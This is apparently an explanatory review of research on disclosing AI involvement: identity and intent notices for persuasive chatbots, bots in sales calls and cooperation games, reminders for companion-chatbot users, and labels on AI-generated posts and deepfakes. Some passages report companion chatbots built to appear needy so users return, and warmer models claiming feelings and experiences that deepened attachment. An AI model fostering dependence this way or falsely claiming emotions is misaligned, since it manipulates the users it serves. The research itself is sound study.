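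The strongest warning reduced the correction of misconceptions by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had held their misconception strongly, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning and 22.1% did so with the strongest one. Warned participants also wrote more and argued more, much like the people in the British experiment who had read the chatbot's instructions. The warning concerned an alleged bias rather than the chatbot's actual instructions, so it was not an intent disclosure. But the result shows that information about a speaker's motives can make people rely on that speaker too little, and that a misleading notice about motives could help anyone who wants the public to ignore accurate information.

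### Human and AI labels on the same chatbot

Nearly everyone in the political experiment knew that they were talking to an AI, so it could not show how an identity notice affects people who don't know. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by giving the same chatbot two different labels. Their 955 participants each held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject, and discussed it with GPT-4o for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert".

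Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy beliefs and 5 points for the others, with no significant difference between the labels. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuaded people through its facts and evidence rather than through any special authority as a machine. If they are right, a label should make little difference even to people who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person, because they are responding to its arguments.

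The comparison has weaknesses. The word "expert" only implied a human. In written comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly referred to their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than out of the AI group (42.7%), although the result held when the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their belief. A Bayesian comparison strongly favoured a model in which neither the label nor the chatbot's tone mattered. But it tested the label, the tone and all their interactions together, so it doesn't show how large the effect of the label alone could be.

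A newer experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), contradicts this result. The researchers recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and included 554 of them in the analysis. They expected the AI label to help because they thought people feel less judged by a machine. To make the human label believable, they described the partner as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours.

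Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points when people were told they were talking to an AI. It fell by 5.9 points more, or nearly twice as much in total, when they were falsely told they were talking to a human. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for part of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of machines when their health is involved, or that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative since the earlier study, but they tested neither idea.

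Their method may also have exaggerated the gap. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and who may be harder to persuade of anything. They did not exclude similarly sceptical people from the AI group. The two experiments do not settle whether an identity notice changes persuasion when it tells people something new. If it does, the notice in the health experiment would have made people hold on to false beliefs more firmly.

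### Sales calls in 2019

The most cited evidence that identity notices have large effects comes from telephone sales and predates chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a bot or a human worker. The calls offered loan renewals, according to *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI sales agents. Bots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When a bot disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, so for every 100 sales without the notice, there were about 20 with it.

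Calls were also shorter after a disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller if the bot identified itself later in the call, or if the customer had used AI before. Sellers may therefore prefer to disclose later, but this leaves customers mistaken for longer.

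These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the bots followed a tight script and far more people have since used AI. The penalty may have shrunk if experience with AI softens the reaction, but Ballot and colleagues found a penalty in 2026 among people selected for having used chatbots. The nearest newer field evidence is a trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *Selling in the Wild*, in which a generative AI chatbot answered questions before a purchase on a large retail platform. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service, without worsening return rates or customer ratings. The trial did not compare disclosed with undisclosed bots, so it neither confirms nor overturns the older finding.

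### Cooperation with bots

The other experiment from 2019 used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains most by defecting while the other cooperates. In one recent version, each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing. Over many rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection.

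In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a game against either another person or a bot running a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner, and told the rest that a human partner was a bot or that a bot partner was a human.

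People cooperated slightly more when their partner was actually a bot than when it was a human, 46% compared with 41%. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This reduction was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and third and lasted through the game. Playing with a cooperative bot did not remove it. The researchers also told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice had essentially no effect on how they played.

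Research since then is divided. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite three studies from 2025 in which cooperation fell when people knew they faced an AI. Their own laboratory experiment with 234 people found no such drop once players could chat. Participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the payoffs given above, against a chatbot running GPT-5.2. They cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more often with the AI than other participants did with a human, although this gap was only borderline significant and faded in the later games.

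The newer experiment doesn't refute the older one. Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which humans played each other in silence, so their results don't show whether people would have penalised a silent AI. They also told everyone truthfully whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the partners differed in behaviour as well as in label. The AI cooperated at the start of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, so people may have been responding to its reliability. The 2019 experiment could separate a partner's identity from its behaviour because it used false labels. The newer study adds the finding that conversation with a modern chatbot can sustain a high level of cooperation even when people know their partner is an AI.

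### Corrected trust or prejudice

If people respond less favorably to a machine after being told it is an AI, they may have trusted it too much before and now trust it about right. Or they may be prejudiced against a machine that would have served them well. We can't tell which without knowing how the machine treats the people who deal with it.

In the cooperation game, the label does not seem to have corrected misplaced trust. People reacted to it even when their partners had made the same moves, and they penalised humans whom the researchers had falsely described as bots. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this prejudice. It probably cost the players money, since those who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), though cooperating may not have caused the higher earnings.

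But a player can treat a bot worse without misjudging it. Anwar and Georgalos describe work by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. They may care less about a program's score because taking points from it harms nobody. This would also explain why advice about treating the bot like a human made no difference, since it addressed a belief the players may not have held.

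The sales calls are harder to judge because purchase rates cannot show whether a loan was good for the person who took it. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in purchases to a subjective bias against machines that were objectively competent, but the competence they measured was skill at selling. Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), an account from Luo's own university, also takes the seller's perspective, presenting the lost sales as a caveat for companies that want to use bots. Some customers may have missed a useful loan because of prejudice against bots, while others may have avoided a bad one that a persuasive bot would have sold them. Records of later repayments, complaints and regrets would help to determine which was more common.

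Even if the penalty is pure prejudice, that doesn't mean bots should pass as people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hidden bots to blind auditions, in which orchestras hide musicians behind a screen so that the jury cannot discriminate against women. They acknowledge that hidden bots raise harder ethical questions, and hold that the people who deal with the bots must make the choice. A bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people could only agree to such deception in advance, as a general policy.

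## Reminding users of companion chatbots that the chatbot is not human

People who use companion chatbots usually chose to talk to a machine, so a notice that the chatbot is not human corrects few false beliefs. They can know what the chatbot is and still feel loved by it, or miss it when a conversation ends. Some lawmakers still want users to be reminded repeatedly, and New York requires a reminder at least every three hours. Nobody appears to have run a trial that randomly assigned companion users to receive repeated reminders or none. The arguments for and against reminders rely on interviews, users' own accounts and experiments on related questions.

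### Attachment without mistaken identity

*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. About a quarter of the discussions concern falling in love with a chatbot, becoming attached to it or marrying it. One member wrote that a companion had to choose in every interaction between being Claude, a commercial AI assistant, and being Aiden, "my husband who is AI". The member could name the product behind the companion but still described it as having an inner conflict. This looks like over-attribution, unless the member was only role-playing.

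People can also become attached to a chatbot without believing that it has human feelings. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had felt that a chatbot was empathetic. Most of them thought a chatbot could not share their emotions or care about them as a person does. They still told it highly sensitive things, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful help. Telling these users that a chatbot has no feelings would only repeat what they already believe, though the sample is too small and too selected to show how common such users are.

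It is also unclear how much of this attachment is a problem. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The reviewers concluded that bonds with chatbots and robots can be personally meaningful, but that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. A regulator therefore has to decide what a reminder is for, such as correcting a false belief, reducing dependence or limiting what people disclose, because it could succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

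False beliefs are hard to count. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. The researchers told everyone it was a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. But when asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about the flow of the conversation, the speed of the replies and whether the chatbot had understood them. As Peters's list of attitudes suggests, a rating on a five-point scale may not reflect a genuine belief.

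### The argument against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher, set out the main objections in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Campos-Castillo explains them in an interview with Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. The simplest objection is that reminders may do nothing, because several studies show that attached users already know the chatbot isn't human. The laws are based on the assumption that remembering this will make people depend on it less.

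They also object that reminders could strengthen attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them, tease them, or turn classmates or coworkers against them. Sharing intimate details tends to make people feel closer to the listener. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human might therefore encourage users to confide more and become more attached.

The researchers worry most that reminders could cause distress. They cite work on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get support from a chatbot but feel sad knowing that it is artificial. A reminder may make someone with no other support more aware of how alone they are. Campos-Castillo adds that it could increase suicidal thoughts in users who want to "join" the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed this wish in a final message, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding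 people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

These steps have very different support:

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Attached users already know the chatbot is not human | Several studies of users |
| People confide because a machine will not judge them | Users' accounts |
| Confiding strengthens attachment | Decades of research on relationships, and partial support from an experiment with a chatbot |
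| A reminder makes people confide more | Inference |
| Knowing that a companion is artificial can cause sadness | Research describing users' experiences |
| A reminder causes distress or suicidal thoughts | Inference, partly from individual cases |

Users are often explicit about why they confide in chatbots. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user says they could speak freely because "there was no real person in the conversation who could judge me".

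In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. On scales of 0 to 100, people who discussed personal topics relied on the AI more than those who discussed policy (by 8.6 points), were more comfortable sharing personal information (6.7 points) and felt better understood (3.5 points). The gap in comfort with sharing grew from about 4 points in the first week to about 9 in the fourth. Personal conversation can therefore deepen some aspects of attachment. But the researchers didn't test reminders, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reminder would make anyone's conversations more personal.

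The first two objections are also in tension. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. A reminder could still lead them to confide more by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, but it might just as well make the chatbot feel less like a friend, which is what lawmakers want. Only a trial can show which effect is larger.

### The best case for reminders

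New York requires reminders to state that the AI companion "is unable to feel human emotion", as well as that it is not human. This addition is aimed at over-attribution and could inform a user who knows that a companion is software but believes that it misses them. Most of the users Cao and colleagues interviewed would learn nothing from it, but they were adults who could explain what they thought a chatbot lacked. Children, and people who half believe that a companion has feelings, may need the message more.

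Repeated reminders may also help people who know that a chatbot is not human but don't keep it in mind. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) describes research in which people behaved as if a machine had a mind but denied that it had one when asked.

Banks and Li also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a reminder. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and had each chat for 15 minutes with "Jackie", a companion made with the app Replika. Before the chat, half read that Jackie was engineered to simulate warmth "without any mind or emotion behind it", while the others read that its warmth came from a deep mind and emotion.

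People who had read the "mindless" description rated Jackie's potential for a close, synchronised bond lower (p = 0.04). Banks and Li report a difference of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but their other statistics imply about 0.8. The descriptions had no significant effect on whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Both groups were sceptical overall.

This is weak evidence that telling people a chatbot has no mind makes it feel less close. Every participant read a description, so the "minded" text may have raised the ratings while the "mindless" text did nothing. Checks on whether participants had absorbed the descriptions were inconclusive. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, and a description read before a first conversation may work differently from a reminder in the third month of a relationship.

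Even a clear result would not settle the policy question, because researchers who doubt the laws do so for opposite reasons. Banks and Li fear that reminders could weaken users' bond with the chatbot and so deprive them of real support, whereas Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that reminders could strengthen that bond. The two pairs would therefore interpret the same fall in attachment differently.

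According to UW-Milwaukee, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and may do less harm when a conversation is not emotionally intense. They want research to establish when to send reminders and when to pause them. Reminders on a fixed timer do not adjust to the conversation, so one might appear just as a user describes a bereavement.

A useful trial would recruit existing users and compare a reminder with both no interruption and a neutral pause of the same length. Without the neutral pause, researchers couldn't tell whether the reminder's words mattered or whether people stopped chatting because they were interrupted. They would need to measure users' distress and how much they disclose to the chatbot, as well as their attachment to it.

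Such a trial could still miss the most serious harm. If reminders led one extra user in 1,000 to attempt suicide, researchers would expect only one extra attempt in a trial with 1,000 people in each group, and they could not distinguish it from chance. Among a million users of a service, the same rate would mean about 1,000 extra attempts. Platforms would have to watch for such harm after introducing reminders, and researchers would have to exclude or closely protect vulnerable people during the trial.

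A reminder could also tell users what the chatbot's makers want from them, which they are less likely to know. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review based on research into human relationships, describes companions that appear needy and dependent on the user's daily return. A message explaining that the company designed this behaviour to bring users back would be an intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that such a disclosure roughly halved a political chatbot's influence, and Banks and Li cite work in which cues about a machine's motives changed how people judged its character. It is unknown whether this would loosen an emotional bond, because people can keep using something after learning its maker's motives, as gamblers do when they know a casino wants their money.

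### What makes people see a mind in a chatbot

A reminder that a chatbot is not human may have little effect if people see a mind in it because of their own needs. If the chatbot's behaviour is what leads them to see one, its developer can change that behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that people's needs matter. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships overall. With roughly 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so smaller benefits or harms remain possible.

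Within the chatbot group, people who most wanted to connect with others tended to see Replika as more humanlike. People who saw it as more humanlike also reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers measured impact as the distance from a neutral answer in either direction, so a large score could mean that the chatbot had helped or harmed those relationships. The association fits their theory that seeing a mind in a chatbot makes it matter more. But they did not randomly assign how humanlike people found Replika, so people whose lives it had already affected may instead have come to see it as more human.

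Two experiments varied the chatbot itself. In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a human name and icon, used informal language, varied its response speed and showed warmth and empathy. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to a factual tone. Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher than the least humanlike on a five-point scale of how human it seemed (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). They did not rate it significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent.

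People also sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the humanlike version. But they did not trust it more in a game where they chose how many points to entrust to the AI. An equivalence test ruled out differences larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The effect on trust may differ between countries. Humanlike features tended to raise reported trust in Brazil, and some lowered it in Japan, but each version had only about 100 users per country.

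These were short conversations about harmless topics. The researchers also set guardrails against deception, which in their first experiment stopped the chatbot from saying that it had a body or emotions. So they tested the effects of a friendly manner more than those of claiming an inner life. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites research by Kang and colleagues in which a system seemed more conscious when it expressed emotions of its own.

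Kirk and colleagues tested a stronger change over a longer time. Besides assigning topics, they varied how much the AI behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The warmest version expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and showed a friend's interest in the user. The coldest was formal and avoided these behaviors.

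The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones among people who used them for four weeks. All outcomes are measured on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
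| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 points |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 points |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Among a further 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warmer versions did not significantly change the belief that AI is really conscious (+0.9 points). This suggests that the belief builds up with repeated use, even in sessions of no more than ten minutes. A reminder sent only after three hours of continuous chat would never have appeared in such short sessions, but one at the start of each session would have.

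The warmer versions had no measurable effect on emotional health over the month (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). But they increased the share of people who grew more attached to the AI while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, and one more for every 11 when warm behaviour was combined with personal topics. Most participants still did not believe that AI is truly conscious, so the experiment mostly shows moderate shifts in a general population. It provides little evidence about people already in a relationship with a companion.

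### Changing how the chatbot talks

Other content on the screen can weaken a reminder's effect. A user may read that the companion cannot feel emotion, and then the companion goes back to telling them how much it missed them. Developers could instead remove the companion's claims to have feelings, and the evidence that this would affect attachment is stronger than any evidence for reminders.

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 kinds of change that make a chatbot's text less humanlike, drawn from earlier research and from rewrites by 350 people. They include removing "I", expressions of empathy, claims of physical experience and questions about the user's feelings. A short reply can need several of these changes. For example, making "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" less humanlike would mean removing the "I", the empathy and the question.

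Few of these changes have been tested. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's text, only five checked whether the changes made the system seem less human. The rewrites that Cheng and colleagues collected are also proposals, and some were poor. One participant edited a chatbot's claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 by changing "teenager" to "young AI". The new sentence disclosed that the speaker was an AI but still implied that it had once been young.

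Some changes could also increase overreliance. Participants often deleted "maybe" and "I think" because doubt seemed human, but those words can help readers decide which claims to check. A developer worried about attachment would do better to remove claims that the chatbot has feelings and keep honest expressions of uncertainty.

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is the best available test of the general approach. It changed emotion, humour, self-disclosure and claims of experience together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from claims to feelings alone. But it suggests that changing many current products could reduce attachment, because attachment peaked with a moderately warm version and the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of warmth.

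Developers may resist, since 76% of the participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment wanted a more humanlike chatbot than the one they had used. That preference may not last. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. They never found the colder versions less helpful than the warmer ones.

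Colder wording would do less to protect privacy. People in the trial were fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version, with an average rating of 68 out of 100, and warmth added only 2.5 points. Cao and colleagues similarly heard from users who confided in chatbots they believed could not care. Limits on what companies store and reuse would protect such users more reliably than a reminder or a change of tone.

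A change of tone can hurt people too. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their AI at the end of the month. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The researchers also mention reports of users in distress after a company altered their companion. It is therefore safer to build a new companion that never claims to have feelings than to suddenly remove those claims from one that a user already loves.

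## Labelling AI-generated text, images and video

A content label indicates whether AI made or altered the content, not whether the content is true. If a newspaper illustrates an accurate flood report with an AI-generated map, and a hoaxer presents a genuine photograph of an old flood as current, a perfect labelling system would label only the map.

In most experiments, people believed labelled content slightly less, even when it was true. Labels had less effect on people's opinions on an issue or their willingness to share a post.

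### How content was made and whether it misleads

Suppose a feed of 1,000 posts contains 200 with AI-generated images and 800 with photographs. Forty of the AI posts make false claims (20%), and so do 80 of the posts with photographs (10%). If the platform labels every AI image and a reader disbelieves every labelled post, the reader avoids 40 false claims but rejects 160 true ones. The other 80 false claims, two-thirds of the total, carry no label. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises on any feed where some posts with AI images are true and some posts without them are false.

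*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. An image generator can add the first kind automatically, but someone has to check a post's claim before warning that it misleads. The researchers compared the two kinds in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

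In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". Only the gap between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers' estimates imply that either statement alone lowered belief by a little over 0.2, so combining them had a larger effect than using one, but less than the sum of their separate effects.

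People also drew conclusions about truth from a label that mentioned only AI. In the second experiment, they found this label more helpful for judging whether content was true or false than the label warning that the content could mislead them. The inference was correct here because every image was misleading. But Wittenberg and colleagues included no accurate posts, so they couldn't test whether the same inference would lead people to reject true claims.

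The "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. The estimated falls in willingness to share were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, with confidence intervals that include falls of up to 0.15 and 0.18. In the first experiment, all three labels that didn't mention AI did reduce willingness to share. People may share an image they know is fake because it is funny or suits their politics. This may not matter if a platform only wants to inform its users, but a platform that wants to slow the spread of a misleading image should label it as misleading.

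### True content loses credibility too

Labels can also reduce belief in true content. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people judged news headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false. The label also made human-written headlines less credible. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to readers assuming that AI had produced the entire story. If so, a label may make readers distrust a story even when the journalist used AI only to tidy up a sentence.

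In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar drawback to labelling images. Their 1,354 participants rated news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as regulators want, but also more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with such images. The researchers conclude that people relied too heavily on the label when judging the claim.

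The drop in belief also appears in a sample that represents the public better than the usual online volunteers. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 people from a panel that recruits British adults from randomly chosen addresses. Everyone read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale.

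Wang and colleagues also tested whether the label made people more worried about misinformation in online news generally. The label did not significantly increase this worry, and judging by the reported statistics, any change was probably no larger than about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. This is reassuring, but general worry is an indirect measure of trust in other content. Participants did not judge a second article, which would have shown more directly whether distrust spreads.

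Part of the penalty may come from unfamiliarity with AI. Wang and colleagues had half their participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in news. The reported estimates imply that the label lowered judged accuracy by about 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation and by about 0.24 points among those who had not. The researchers had expected the explanation to make the penalty larger.

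### Labels and persuasion

People can doubt a text's accuracy and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In the study, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, from 0 to 100. They rated it again after reading an argument for the policy written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

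Support rose by 9.74 points on average. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). But the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it.

Attitude change differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The data are therefore compatible with the label removing up to 1.7 points, slightly less than a fifth of the message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues ran no equivalence test, so their title slightly overstates the result, but a large reduction is unlikely.

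Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's identity notice also did not reduce persuasion, but nearly everyone in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues' label had no measurable effect on persuasion either, even though it gave most readers new information. Among readers who saw no label, only 31% thought AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the rest were unsure.

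The message may have been slightly more persuasive when labelled as human-written than when labelled as AI-written. When the researchers excluded people who didn't believe the label they saw, the message shifted attitudes 1.82 points less under the AI label than under the human label, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). But labelling laws generally don't require labels on human writing, so the comparison between the AI label and no label matters more for policy.

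The experiment's conditions may have favoured the AI. The word "expert" makes the model sound more credible than an ordinary "AI-generated" label would. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, which readers can assess without knowing the author, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. A label might matter more for a personal story, whose persuasiveness depends on someone having lived it.

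Wang and colleagues also found no significant effect of their label on support for universal basic income. Their result is weaker evidence about persuasion because everyone read an article and nobody rated the policy beforehand, so the study didn't measure how much the article changed people's views. If the article persuaded few people, even a label that reduces persuasion would have made little difference.

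### An experiment in which false posts gained credibility

In an experiment in spring 2024, 433 people in China each rated the credibility of eight posts about health and food, written in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from accurate material and four from rumours that an official fact-checking site had debunked. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red label at the top identifying it as AI-generated.

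The label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. The published coefficients appear to imply a rise of about 0.7 points, which is very large for a label. A label with these effects would make people worse at telling true posts from false ones.

The researchers suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims sound factual, but also as cold, which makes true explanations less convincing. They didn't test this account. A simpler one is that the label merely made people less sure of their judgment, so they gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale. The researchers had used a pretest to select true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so this shift would have lowered the ratings of true posts and raised those of false posts without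 anyone coming to believe the false ones.

Because the researchers assigned labels at random, the label probably changed ratings in this sample, but it is much less certain that it would do so elsewhere. Only four posts were false, and the researchers deliberately chose ones that weren't very convincing. All the posts lacked usernames, likes and other cues that people use on a real network. Participants also saw labelled and unlabelled posts in the same session, so a missing label on a false post may have affected its rating too.

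The researchers attribute the contrast with Western results partly to more favourable attitudes to AI in China, but they had no comparison group in another country. Within their sample, though, the label lowered ratings of true posts more among people who were more negative about AI. On one of the two topics, it also raised these people's ratings of false posts less.

Altay and Gilardi, Wittenberg and colleagues, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues all found that labels lowered belief in false claims. The Chinese result therefore needs to be replicated with more posts and with falsehoods that people find convincing. Until then, it gives good reason to test any proposed label on both true and false content, but it does not establish that labels generally increase belief in misinformation.

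### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

A deepfake is a realistic video, made or altered with AI, that appears to show someone saying or doing something they never said or did. The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure to address deepfakes. If disclosure worked perfectly, viewers of a labelled deepfake would judge the person in it as if they had never seen the video.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first two, participants watched a local official in a bar apparently admit to taking a bribe. In the third, they watched a vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. The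 researchers also filmed genuine versions with actors, and made a version of the bribery video in which background noise hid the confession.

The table shows the share of people in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Video and warning | Bribe | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 62.5% | Not tested |
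| Deepfake, specific warning | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine video, general warning | 82.1% | Not tested |
| Genuine video, specific warning (false) | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession hidden by noise | 10.4% | Not tested |

The specific warning removed about half of the bribery deepfake's influence, measured against the version with the hidden confession. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the rest, because among people who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake, between 45% and 54% in each experiment still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. The groups were small, however. Only 34 people saw the bribery deepfake with the specific warning in the second experiment, so the true value of the 47.1% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 63%.

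The official was fictional, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Some may have answered within the story, just as someone can call a film character guilty of murder without mistaking the film for evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested confusion about the fiction. The experiments show that a warning doesn't erase the video's effect on such answers, but a labelled deepfake of a real politician may have a smaller or larger effect.

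In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in much larger samples and gave participants more information. In each of two experiments, 1,250 UK adults read witness statements about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman accusing a local politician of being the driver, while a control group saw no video. A warning stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

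The warning reduced judgments of guilt by about 0.8 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, going by the reported test statistics. But warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some versions also introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, this introduction and the warning cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with a video of a respected doctor shown without a warning.

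Some of this remaining influence may be reasonable, since "likely to be false" leaves room for the accusation to be true. Spearing and colleagues favour another explanation, from research on corrections. When people learn that part of a story is false, they are left with a gap (here, who was driving). If nobody offers another answer, they keep using the discredited one. If so, a label that also reported what really happened should work better than one that only identifies the fake, but the researchers did not test that.

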